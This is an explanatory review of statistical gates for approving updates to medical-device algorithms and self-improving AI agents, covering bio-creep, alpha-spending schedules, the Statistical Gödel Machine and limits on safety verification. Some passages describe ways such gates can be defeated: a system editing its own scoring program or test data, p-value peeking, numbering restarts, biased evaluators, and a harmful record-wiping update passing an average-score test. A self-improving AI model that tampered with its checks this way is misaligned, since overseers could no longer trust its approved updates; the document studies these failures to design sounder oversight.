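The FDA has traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting a manufacturer agree on a protocol with the agency in advance and then release, without another review, any update that satisfied it. The proposal left open what the protocol should require. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; published in *Biometrics* in 2021) compared several possible rules.

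One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked vessels in brain scans. It flags 87% of real blockages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 89% of clear scans (its specificity). An update that flags more real blockages may also flag more clear scans, so requiring improvement on both measures would block many useful changes. They therefore call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and not worse on any by more than a fixed margin, which they set at 5 percentage points.

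Drug regulators use similar non-inferiority tests to check whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an existing one. When these tests are repeated, small losses can add up. If each of five updates scores 4 points lower than the version before it, all five are within the margin, but the last is 20 points worse than the original. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Software is more exposed to it because a manufacturer can propose a new version every month and see how earlier versions scored.

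The policies that Feng and colleagues studied include two simple ones that test each update at the 5% level, one against the original model and the other against the current model. Neither limits the errors that build up over many tests.

Two further policies count an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any model approved earlier, so a series of small losses eventually counts as an error. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals in the last 15 time steps at or below 0.2. The other limits bad approvals relative to the number of proven improvements, so a manufacturer that proves more improvements is allowed more bad approvals.

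The policy that limits the number of bad approvals sets an error level αₖ for each new model. It compares that model with the previously approved models in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first comparison the model fails. Each comparison can use all of αₖ, because a bad update can be approved only if it passes the earliest comparison in which it is truly unacceptable, and the chance of that is at most αₖ. Data for a comparison arrive over several time steps, so a Pocock-type spending function divides αₖ among the looks at the data.

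The table gives the sensitivity of the approved models in three of the simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final model | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve: final model | Every proposal is much better: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | no better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
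| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with the current model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit the ratio of bad approvals | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each proposed update raised one measure by 1.25 points and lowered the other by 2.5, alternating which measure improved. About nine of these updates passed a comparison with the current model, and the final model was 7 points worse than the original on both measures. In the second simulation, about 42 updates passed a comparison with the original, because a model could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat a weak first version.

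The error-controlling policies avoided both failures, but they were the slowest to adopt large improvements. If every proposal is good, approving everything is best. A regulator who doesn't know what a manufacturer will propose has more reason to accept slower adoption in exchange for the protection.

These results assume that patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the models' ranking kept changing, the policy that limits bad approvals approved models that looked better only for a while. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the original model.

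Feng and colleagues limited bad approvals within a window of 15 time steps because a limit over the product's whole life would have made later approvals too rare. Most later designs for AI systems set a lifetime limit despite this drawback.

### Replacing the spending function with a series

To keep a lifetime limit, a developer needs an allowance for every test, however many there turn out to be, and the allowances must never add up to more than the error budget δ. A convergent series of positive terms can provide these allowances because it has infinitely many terms but a finite sum. The simplest example gives half the budget to the first test, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on.

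Another common choice is αₖ = δ/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), almost everything cancels when the terms are added, and the total after n tests is

δ × n/(n+1),

which approaches δ but never reaches it. A third schedule, αₖ = 6δ/(π²k²), relies on the fact that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6.

The table shows the allowances for a 5% budget. The last two rows are for a developer who knows there will be exactly 20 tests. The harmonic schedule gives test k a share proportional to 1/k. It works only when the last test is known in advance, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

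| Schedule | Test 1 | Test 5 | Test 10 | Test 20 | Left after test 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, δ/2ᵏ | 2.5% | 0.16% | 0.0049% | 0.000005% | 0.000005% |
| δ/[k(k+1)] | 2.5% | 0.17% | 0.045% | 0.012% | 0.24% |
| 6δ/(π²k²) | 3.0% | 0.12% | 0.030% | 0.0076% | 0.15% |
| Equal split over 20 tests | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Harmonic over 20 tests | 1.4% | 0.28% | 0.14% | 0.069% | 0 |

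Halving allows more error than δ/[k(k+1)] on the second, third and fourth tests, but almost none by the tenth. A developer who expects a long series will prefer a slower decline. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) describes a family of schedules, including 6δ/(π²k²), in which the allowance is proportional to 1/k^q for some q above 1. A q close to 1 moves allowance from early tests to late ones. With q = 1.1, the first test gets 0.47%, but the thousandth gets about 80 times as much as it would with q = 2.

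Any schedule that divides a fixed error budget among an endless series of tests uses 99% of it within some finite number of tests, leaving 1% for all the tests that follow. If the kth test gets δ/[k(k+1)], that number is 99. The O'Brien-Fleming approach saves most of the budget for the final analysis, so it can't be used when there is no final analysis.

The constant that scales the series also matters. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses terms proportional to 1/[k ln²(k+1)], which decline more slowly than 1/k². Before scaling, these terms add up to about 3.39, so each has to be divided by 3.39 to keep the total within the budget. Dividing by 2, which Sengupta calls the obvious choice, would spend about 1.69 times the budget, and a nominal 5% limit would really be 8.5%.

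Statisticians also call this method alpha-spending, although Lan and DeMets's alpha-spending solves a different problem. According to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), the method goes back to Foster and Stine in 2008. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes it as an online version of the weighted Bonferroni correction, which divides an error rate among several tests in unequal shares. Both papers use it to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection across a sequence of tests.

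### Many updates tested once

A clinical trial tests one hypothesis several times, and Lan and DeMets's equations make use of the overlap in data between those tests. The trial also stops when it rejects the null hypothesis, so it can produce at most one false positive.

Each update in a series requires a test of a new hypothesis on fresh data. An approval doesn't end the series, so several false approvals are possible. The datasets also don't overlap, so the developer has no overlap to exploit, and adding up the tests' error allowances only slightly overstates the chance of at least one false approval. If every update were useless and the tests were independent, that chance would be 4.9% under the δ/[k(k+1)] schedule with a 5% budget.

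### Proof of the limit

The proof relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events happening is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Adding the chances double-counts cases where two events happen together, so the sum may be too high but never too low.

As before, Hₖ is the event that the k-th update brings no improvement, and a false approval happens when Hₖ is true and the update passes.

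1. Just before the k-th test, everything that has happened so far determines the candidate, the incumbent and the level αₖ. It also determines whether Hₖ is true, although nobody knows the answer.
2. If Hₖ is true, a valid test passes the candidate with probability at most αₖ, given that history. If Hₖ is false, a false approval can't happen. Either way, the chance of a false approval at this test is at most αₖ.
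3. Averaged over all possible histories, the chance of a false approval at test k is therefore at most the average value of αₖ.
4. By the union bound, the chance of at least one false approval is at most the average value of α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …. This sum never exceeds δ in any history, so its average doesn't either.

The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, and the tester may use earlier results to choose the next level, as long as the levels add up to no more than δ.

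However, the tester must fix each level before seeing that test's data. Suppose a tester with a 5% budget looks at the p-value first. If it is 0.03, the tester sets the level at 3% and approves the update. If it is 0.40, the tester sets the level at zero and keeps the whole budget. By the first approval, the tester has recorded no more than 5% of spending. But every useless update passes if its p-value is below 0.05, so twenty useless updates have a 64% chance of producing at least one false approval, the same as with no budget. The proof fails at step 2 because the level depends on the data it is used to judge.

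### Failed attempts and restarts

A test uses up part of the error allowance even if the update fails, because running the test created a risk that a useless update would pass. If the test numbering went back to 1 after every rejection, each useless update would be tested at the 2.5% level, and twenty of them would produce at least one false approval about 40% of the time.

A restart can have the same effect by accident. If a program crashes after reading the test data but before recording the result, and then repeats the test under the same number, the candidate gets two chances to pass with the error allowance for one. Wu and colleagues therefore require the system to save the reservation of a number permanently before it reveals any data. Two candidates tested in the same round also need separate numbers, unless a single test is valid for both.

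In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) adds that the numbering must continue after the developer withdraws an update or changes how the system generates proposals. Restarting the numbering after either event adds another δ to the limit on false approvals.

A developer can screen a thousand ideas on development data without using any of the error budget, because no update can enter service based on that screening alone. A candidate uses part of the budget only when it takes a confirmation test that could lead to its adoption.

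### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data. The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in October 2025 and substantially revised in 2026, replaces the proof with a statistical test. It handles each update in five steps.

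1. **Propose.** The system generates changes and may screen them on development data.
2. **Freeze.** It selects one candidate and fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way it will sample data and the test.
3. **Reserve.** It gives the attempt the next number k and permanently records the allowance αₖ.
4. **Test.** It runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same fresh examples and compares their scores.
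5. **Adopt or keep.** If the candidate passes, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise the old one stays. In both cases αₖ is gone, and the next proposal starts from whichever version is now in use.

The system must not be able to modify the scoring program, the confirmation data, the test or the record of alpha spent. If the developer changes any of these, the old guarantee doesn't apply to the new setup.

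With probability at least 1 − δ, every adopted change improves the average score, provided the scoring rule stays the same. This guarantee does not ensure progress, because a system that rejected every proposal would also satisfy it.

For tests that a developer may check repeatedly, Wu and colleagues use an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose error guarantee holds no matter when the developer looks or stops. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that the candidate is better. If the gambler stakes a quarter of that wealth each time, it grows by 25% when the candidate succeeds on a task the incumbent fails, and shrinks by 25% in the opposite case. If the candidate is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The candidate therefore passes once the wealth reaches 1/αₖ.

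With the δ/[k(k+1)] schedule and a 5% budget, the required wealth is 40 for the first test, 2,200 for the tenth and 8,400 for the twentieth. A candidate that won every comparison would need 17, 35 and 41 wins to reach these levels.

### Results on a numerical task

The main experiment used a small problem for which Wu and colleagues could compute the right answers. A program estimated 36 integrals by cutting an interval into slices, and each update changed the number of slices. The score was the share of the 36 estimates that fell within a set tolerance. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposed updates. A screen compared the program before and after the proposed update on eight randomly chosen tasks, and a confirmation test used up to 1,024 more.

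| Policy | Runs with at least one false approval | Final score | Average paired evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt whatever passes the screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each update at the 5% level | none seen | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, δ = 5% | none seen | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

With screening alone, every run that had a false approval included at least one update that lowered the score. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoided these errors but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Its zero errors in 2,000 runs are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.19%.

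The result supports confirming updates on fresh data, but not the lifetime budget. Testing each update at 5%, with no limit on the total, did just as well and needed slightly fewer evaluations. With a stricter tolerance, even the screen alone made no errors. All three policies that adopted updates then reached the same final score, but the Statistical Gödel Machine used about three times as many evaluations as the screen.

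### Useless updates and harmful ones

A second set of simulations did show a difference between the lifetime budget and separate 5% tests. In these simulations, 30% of proposals had no effect on a made-up score, and the rest raised or lowered it. Over 40 rounds, 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with separate tests had a false approval, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the lifetime budget.

At least 98.7% of this gain came from runs in which separate tests had approved an update with no effect. Approvals of harmful updates were already rare, at no more than one in 2,000 runs. The lifetime budget also made the system miss useful updates. In one setting it adopted 5.03 useful updates per run instead of 5.36, and in another, where the improvements were smaller, it adopted 0.32 instead of 1.30. The budget lowered the system's final score in all four settings.

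In these simulations, the lifetime budget was a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants a better product. The definition of a false approval counts an update that only wastes effort the same as one that lowers quality. A developer could instead test whether an update makes the system worse by more than some margin, but would then need protection against bio-creep, in which small losses within the margin accumulate over many updates.

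The short runs also made separate tests look better. In a typical run, about 12 of the 40 proposals had no effect, and fewer than 4 of those passed the screen. The confirmation test was also conservative, so each of these had about a 1% chance of passing it instead of 5%. If proposals of the same quality had continued for 400 rounds, the chance of a false approval with separate tests would have risen to about a third, while the lifetime budget would still have capped it at 5%.

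### A run on real images

Wu and colleagues also used the procedure to train an image classifier. They trained a network to sort images into 100 categories, made three copies, and trained each copy a little longer with a different learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. The copy that performed best on the development data became the candidate. For the confirmation test, they drew 25,000 images at random from a separate pool, with repeats allowed.

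| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Gain on development data | 11.7 points | 0.43 points |
| Images only the candidate got right | 3,941 | 401 |
| Images only the incumbent got right | 954 | 405 |
| Decision | adopt | keep the incumbent |

On a final set of 12,804 images not used in either decision, the adopted network scored 77.35%, up from 65.36%. The rejected candidate scored 77.39%, so rejecting it made almost no difference. The two attempts used 3.33 of the 5 percentage points in the error budget.

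The run shows that the five steps work in practice, including the return to the adopted version for the next proposal. Two attempts are too few to check the long-run error rate, and a separate 5% test for each attempt would have led to the same two decisions. The guarantee covers only accuracy on the chosen pool of images. Each test draws a new random sample from that pool after the candidate is frozen, so the guarantee holds for the pool even if some images appear again. But a system that learns from many rounds of results could improve on the pool without improving on other images.

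In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues also withdrew support for some earlier results. Their original figures marked updates in two other learning experiments as accepted, but the error bounds in those figures did not justify the labels.

They also acknowledge that the method does not limit catastrophic losses, because it tests an average score. Suppose an update to the file agent raises its success rate from 90% to 92%, but also makes it wipe a customer's records once in 10,000 tasks. Even if each wipe counts as a failure, the average still rises by 1.99 points. With enough data the update would pass, and this would not be a false approval, because the average did rise.

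### What other tests certify

Three other designs from 2026 also give each test a share of a lifetime budget. They come from Sengupta, from Lonkar, and from Sun, Zeng and Wang (*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*). They differ mainly in what must be shown about an update.

| Design | What a passing update has shown | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sengupta | It is not worse than the incumbent by more than a set tolerance | The developer knows how strongly an update changes the data the system will meet |
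| Lonkar | It is meaningfully better than the incumbent on one main measure, and not much worse than a fixed reference version on any protected measure | The test samples are fresh and representative, and a trusted evaluation method measures the right thing |
| Sun and colleagues | Its rate of false positives is acceptably low in every simulated scenario | Real studies resemble the simulated ones, and the system can't tell them apart |

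Sengupta's design is for AI agents that edit their own instructions and tools. Its tolerance allows bio-creep, since each approved edit may be slightly worse than the last. Sengupta also does not prove that the overall limit holds when an agent's edits change the data used to judge it. In a test on 52 programming problems, the approval rule accepted no edits. That run still solved 36 problems, compared with 29 for a control run with the same effective settings, so a difference of seven problems could arise by chance.

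Lonkar's fixed reference is meant to prevent bio-creep. Any new reference must pass a test against the old one, and that test takes its own share of the error budget. If an update may be 2 points worse than the current reference, and each new reference may be 1 point worse than the one before, then after three replacements an approved update can be at most 5 points worse than the original.

The design also spends half its budget on checking the evaluator, for example an AI model that grades answers and may overrate a candidate because of its style. Lonkar simulated updates that lowered performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an evaluator that overrated them by 0.25. The design approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series without the check, and in none with it. But when the sample used for the check showed a bias of only 0.05, the design approved a harmful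 update in all 3,000 series. The check also requires a lot of data. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first candidate needs about 85,000 observations per measure and the hundredth about 232,000. Lonkar has not tried the design on a real agent.

Sun and colleagues apply the budget to AI agents that carry out statistical tests. One agent decides whether two versions of a medicine deliver the same amount of drug to the body, and the other decides whether a new feature makes users of a shopping app more likely to buy. Each time a developer changes an agent, its false positive rate may change. The researchers run every new version on simulated studies with no real effect, and approve it only if they can be confident that it gives false positives at most 4.52% of the time.

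The figure of 4.52% leaves room for a mistaken approval. Sun and colleagues allow a 0.5% chance of ever approving a version that exceeds the limit. In the worst case such a version would be wrong every time, so the chance of a false positive in any one study is at most

0.5% + 99.5% × 4.52% = 5%.

This is the same reasoning as the earlier limit δ + Nτ.

In the experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without any checks, the agents' false positive rates reached 9.8% in the medicine example and 18.3% in the shopping example. With the budget, the highest rates were 4.5% and 4.4%. The final agents had 82% and 96% of the power achieved by an ideal developer who could estimate every version's true error rate.

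In one run, Claude proposed that the shopping agent check its results every day, which raised its false positive rate to 17%. After this version failed the test, Claude designed a rule much like those used in group sequential trials, which allowed an early launch only for very small p-values and used an adjusted threshold on the last day.

Sun and colleagues also tried a rule that approved any update shown to increase the agent's power. Under this rule, the agent's false positive rate exceeded 5% in every run of the medicine example and in 95% of runs of the shopping example, where the rate reached 82%. An agent that declares effects more readily finds more of the real ones, so its power increases even as its conclusions become less reliable. A budget for false approvals would not have corrected this, because the updates did increase power.

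The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In the medicine example, the researchers tested approved versions in 690 other scenarios, and the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 24 of them, reaching at most 5.8%. Generating fresh simulated data takes only computing time, however, which makes the stricter levels of later tests easier to meet.

Developers who test on real tasks may not have enough new ones for every update. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) presents REUSE, a method for agents that must use the same benchmark repeatedly. REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every approved change is a real improvement on the underlying tasks. In live experiments, it reduced the share of approvals that were false from as much as 20.7% to zero, and the final agents performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

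## Why later tests become too hard to pass

An endless spending schedule always leaves some of the error budget for another test. But the allowance for each test keeps shrinking, so later updates need more evidence to pass. Eventually the allowance may be too small for any update to pass, and the budget has then run out in practice even though some of it remains. How soon this happens depends on how fast the allowance shrinks and whether the developer can gather more evidence for later tests.

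### The cost of a smaller allowance

Consider again a test that an update passes only if it completes n tasks without causing harm, this time with a limit τ of 10⁻⁴, or one harmful task in 10,000. A system that causes harm at exactly this rate passes with probability (1 − τ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−τn). The developer must make n large enough to bring this probability down to αₖ, so

n ≈ ln(1/αₖ) / τ.

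A single test at 5% takes about 30,000 tasks. With a 5% budget and the schedule δ/[k(k+1)], the tenth test has an allowance of 0.045% and takes about 77,000. The table shows how the number of tasks grows under this and other schedules.

| Schedule, with a 5% budget | Test 1 | Test 10 | Test 100 | Test 1,000 | Growth from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifetime budget, 5% each time | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | none |
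| Equal split over 1,000 tests | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 | none |
| Proportional to 1/[k ln²(k+1)] | 35,000 | 83,000 | 119,000 | 150,000 | 4.3-fold |
| δ/[k(k+1)] | 37,000 | 77,000 | 122,000 | 168,000 | 4.6-fold |
| Halving, δ/2ᵏ | 37,000 | 99,000 | 723,000 | 7.0 million | about 190-fold |

The number of tasks depends on the logarithm of the allowance, so even a very small allowance can be practical. Under δ/[k(k+1)], the latest test needs about 14,000 more tasks each time the number of tests doubles, while under halving each test needs about 6,900 more than the one before. Over 1,000 tests, the first schedule requires about 148 million tasks in total and halving about 3.5 billion.

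These are the fewest tasks that could lead to an approval, and a system passes only if it causes no harm in any of them. A system with a true rate of harm p passes with probability about αₖ^(p/τ). If p is a tenth of the limit τ, the system has a 69% chance of passing the first test under δ/[k(k+1)], 46% at the tenth and 19% at the thousandth. Under halving, it has essentially no chance at the thousandth. The developer could improve these odds by running more tasks per test and allowing a few failures.

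### When the evidence can't grow

Suppose the developer can run only 100,000 test tasks per update. An update that fails none of them passes only if the test's allowance is at least 0.0045%. Under halving, the tenth test is the last that any update could pass. Under δ/[k(k+1)], the last is the 32nd. An equal split across 1,000 tests keeps all of them passable, but the developer has to fix the number of tests in advance.

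Most real updates lose their chance of approval well before such a cutoff. Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly that chance falls in their simulations with a made-up score. Their candidate beats the incumbent in 55% of comparisons and loses the rest. They checked the evidence after 32, 128 and 512 comparisons, with 512 the maximum for the confirmation test. The table gives the candidate's chance of passing and the highest chance that any valid test could achieve with the same allowance and number of comparisons.

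| Test | Allowance | Chance of passing the test used | Chance with the best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with no lifetime budget | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Approval was unlikely partly because of how the test worked and partly because it was capped at 512 comparisons. The test worked like staking 20% of the available wealth on every comparison, which does slightly worse than break even in the long run when the chance of winning is 55%. The best possible test counts the candidate's wins over all 512 comparisons. It would have tripled the chance of approval at the tenth test, but only to 14.6%. Even with the best test, an 80% chance of approval requires about 1,700 comparisons at the tenth test and about 3,800 at the thousandth.

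*Online multiple hypothesis testing*, a review by Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), reports a similar loss of power. The researchers simulated 1,000 tests, each based on a single noisy measurement, and varied the share of hypotheses with a real effect. With a 5% lifetime budget, the tests found fewer than 20% of the real effects whatever that share was. The review describes low power as a general weakness of alpha-spending, because the chance of rejecting a null hypothesis tends to zero as the series goes on. However, every simulated test had the same amount of data, and a developer who can run longer tests later in the series may avoid this loss of power.

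### A proof that approvals eventually stop

Wu and colleagues prove that approvals stop if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength. A falling chance of approval alone wouldn't guarantee this. If the chance at test k were 1/k, it would tend to zero, but the expected number of approvals would still grow without limit.

The proof measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are with the actual candidate than with one that brings no improvement. Suppose this ratio cannot exceed some number C in any test.

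1. The chance of approving the candidate is the total probability of all the results that would lead to approval.
2. Each of those results is at most C times as probable as it would be with a useless candidate.
3. A useless candidate would produce one of them with probability at most αₖ, because the test is valid.
4. The chance of approval is therefore at most Cαₖ, even if the candidate is excellent.

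Adding this up over the whole series gives

expected number of approvals ≤ C(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …) ≤ Cδ.

Since the expected number of approvals is finite, the chance of infinitely many is zero. This holds even if the tests are dependent and the improvements don't become smaller.

For a test with 512 win-or-lose comparisons, each result is at most twice as probable as it would be with even odds, so C is at most 2⁵¹². The proof then limits the expected number of approvals to a 153-digit number, which is too large to indicate when a real system would stop improving. A direct calculation is more informative. If every candidate won 55% of comparisons and the developer used the best possible test, the schedule δ/[k(k+1)] with a 5% budget would allow about 13 approvals on average, however long the series ran. Fewer than three of these would come from the first ten tests.

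Wu and colleagues say that a lifetime error budget doesn't always lead to stagnation. If the developer runs longer tests over time, the strongest possible evidence grows too, and no single C covers every test. In the example above, a developer who could raise the number of comparisons to 1,700 by the tenth test and 3,800 by the thousandth, and keep raising it in the same way, could approve 80% of these candidates indefinitely with the same 5% budget.

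### Smaller improvements

Later tests may also be harder because the updates themselves bring smaller gains. For a conservative test of average scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is large enough to detect a gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

With the δ/[k(k+1)] schedule, a 5% budget and 90% power, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 59,000 examples at the first test and 158,000 at the thousandth, or 2.7 times as many. If a developer's improvements shrink from 2 points to 1, the number of examples needed quadruples, which is a larger increase than a thousand tests of alpha spending produce.

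The number of runs needed for testing has to rise as a system approaches a perfect score, because little room for improvement remains. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Let u be the gap between the agent's average score and a perfect 1, and Z the share of its runs that count as failures. In the worst case, any valid procedure with at least an even chance of approving a real improvement needs, on average, at least Z/(10u) runs to assess a similar candidate that makes the agent worse. This minimum is low in practice. If a fifth of runs fail and the gap is 0.001, it is only 20 runs. But it doubles whenever the gap halves, whatever test or stopping rule is used.

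Cai and colleagues also show how too little evidence can stop progress early in a series. They generated 288 candidate updates to an agent that solves data-science programming problems, and judged each on 48 tasks. To pass, an update had to add at least 5 points to the overall score through tasks the agent had been failing, without changing its results too much on the others. Only two passed. After running the candidates on separate tasks, the researchers estimated that 26% to 39% had met the target, depending on how the agent generated them.

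These shares are uncertain, and the interval around the highest runs from 13.5% to 64.6%. But fresh runs confirmed that at least one rejected candidate was good. In its original test, it appeared to gain 14.6 points from previously failed tasks, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8, just short of the required 5. The later runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. The small number of test tasks was the obstacle in this experiment, and a larger error allowance would have been one way to overcome it.

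### A limit on safety gates

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes a broader argument about gates that sort updates into safe and unsafe. Such a gate accepts an update if some of its features fall within a certain range. αₖ is the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe update at step k, and TPRₖ, the true positive rate, is the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens asks whether the αₖ can add up to a finite total while the TPRₖ add up to infinity, so that the system keeps improving at limited risk.

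The two rates are linked because safe and unsafe updates can look alike. If every combination of features found among safe updates also occurs among unsafe ones, the gate can't accept any safe updates without risking some unsafe ones. Scrivens uses a standard inequality to put a number on this:

TPRₖ ≤ C × αₖ^β.

C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. To derive the inequality, Scrivens writes TPRₖ as the gate's chance of accepting an unsafe update, with each possible update weighted by how common it is among safe updates relative to unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality then bounds this by the product of C, which depends only on the overlap, and αₖ^β, which depends only on how often the gate accepts unsafe updates.

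The main theorem covers schedules in which αₖ falls at least as fast as c/kᵖ, for some c and some p above 1. The inequality then limits TPRₖ to a constant divided by k^(pβ). If the overlap is large enough, some choice of β keeps pβ above 1, so the true positive rates have a finite sum. The theorem applies to δ/[k(k+1)], where p is 2, and to halving, which falls faster than 1/kᵖ for any p.

Later tests can reject almost every safe update. Suppose the gate scores each update with a single number that follows a bell curve for safe updates and another for unsafe ones, with the two averages one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate accepts about 26% of safe updates when αₖ is 5%. Under the schedule δ/[k(k+1)] with a 5% budget, it accepts only about 1% at the tenth test. Even if every proposal were safe, it would accept an average of about 0.6 updates over the infinite series.

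Scrivens acknowledges an exception for schedules that decline very slowly, such as those proportional to 1/(k ln²k). Their terms have a finite sum, but the sum of those terms raised to the power β may be infinite, so the argument no longer shows that acceptances stop. *Interactive Martingale Tests for the Global Null* (2019) also supports the exception. With such a schedule and normally distributed data, a series of tests of real effects is certain to reject a null hypothesis eventually, even if the effects slowly shrink. For independent tests, that certainty requires the individual chances of rejection to add up to infinity.

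This doesn't contradict the proof by Wu and colleagues. A single measurement from a bell curve can be extreme enough to pass any threshold, but the most extreme result a test with 512 comparisons can produce is 512 wins.

### The ceiling for a fixed number of steps

Even with the best schedule, acceptances may be rare. For N steps and false acceptance rates that add up to B, Scrivens shows that the expected number of safe updates accepted is at most

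N × TPR(B/N),

where TPR(x) is the best true positive rate available at a false acceptance rate of x. The gate reaches this ceiling by dividing B equally among the steps. Each increase in the false acceptance rate at a step brings a smaller increase in the true positive rate than the last, so an unequal division loses more at the strict steps than it gains at the lenient ones.

With groups one standard deviation apart and B set to 1, the ceiling is about 9 acceptances in 100 steps, 18 in 1,000 and 87 in a million. Setting B to 1 is very permissive, since it allows one unsafe acceptance on average if every proposal is unsafe. With the 5% budget used above, the ceiling for a million steps is between seven and eight acceptances.

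The ceiling depends heavily on how different safe and unsafe updates look. For a million steps and B = 1, it is 87 if the two groups are one standard deviation apart, about 2,950 if they are two apart, and about 39,800 if they are three apart.

A developer can increase this separation by testing more. If the gate uses an update's average score on n test tasks, the separation grows with the square root of n, so quadrupling the tasks doubles it. The theorem assumes a fixed separation, which makes sense for a gate that inspects a new model's parameters but not for one that can run the model as often as necessary. Scrivens extends the theorem to two groups that change over time, but only if the difference between them stays below a fixed limit. A separation that keeps growing violates that condition and the one in Wu and colleagues' proof.

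The ceiling depends on the same assumption. Scrivens presents the ceiling as an alternative for cases where conditions change, but its formula uses the same curve for the true positive rate at every step. If better evidence later improves that curve, the ceiling rises.

Scrivens lists other cases that the theory doesn't cover, including updates whose parameters are limited to certain values, systems so far from danger that they need no gate, and short deployments where a modest number of acceptances is enough. A developer could also restrict updates beforehand to a kind known to be safe.

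### Verification as a way out

Scrivens proposes replacing the gate with a sound verifier, which accepts an update only if it can prove that the update is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so approvals use none of the error budget and the allowance never shrinks.

The simplest version starts from a system already known to be safe. Let m be the margin between its behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and let L be the most that its behaviour can change per unit change in its parameters. An update that moves the parameters by less than m/L changes the behaviour by less than m, so the verifier accepts it. The accepted updates form a ball of radius m/L around the original parameters.

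The two gates differ in the information they have, though Scrivens describes this as a fundamental difference between verification and classification. The ball contains only safe updates, so the theorem's assumption that safe and unsafe updates overlap everywhere is false for a gate that takes all the parameters as input. A classifier given m and L could draw exactly the same boundary. The difficult part is finding a correct value of L, especially for large models.

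Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, allowing changes only to a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. An update counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. Scrivens estimated L by nudging the parameters in 100 random directions, and multiplied the result by five for safety. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens concluded that the verifier accepted no unsafe changes and 35.2% of the safe ones.

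Neither figure means as much as it may seem to:

- The true positive rate is 50 divided by 142, the total number of safe changes in the sample. It reflects how many changes Scrivens chose to draw from inside and outside the ball, and says little about the updates a real developer would propose.
- The formula m/L gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53. The uncapped ball would have reached 38 times as far. If any of the eight unsafe changes lay within that distance, the estimate of L was too low.
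- Fifty safe results alone show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 6% of changes inside the ball are unsafe. A stronger claim depends on L being correct.

Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee for GPT-2 is conditional on the estimate of L. The paper derives a value of L mathematically for this kind of model, but the resulting ball is so small that about three and a half ordinary training steps would take the model outside it. Low perplexity is also a weak standard of safety, since a model can predict text well and still give dangerous advice.

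### The companion experiments

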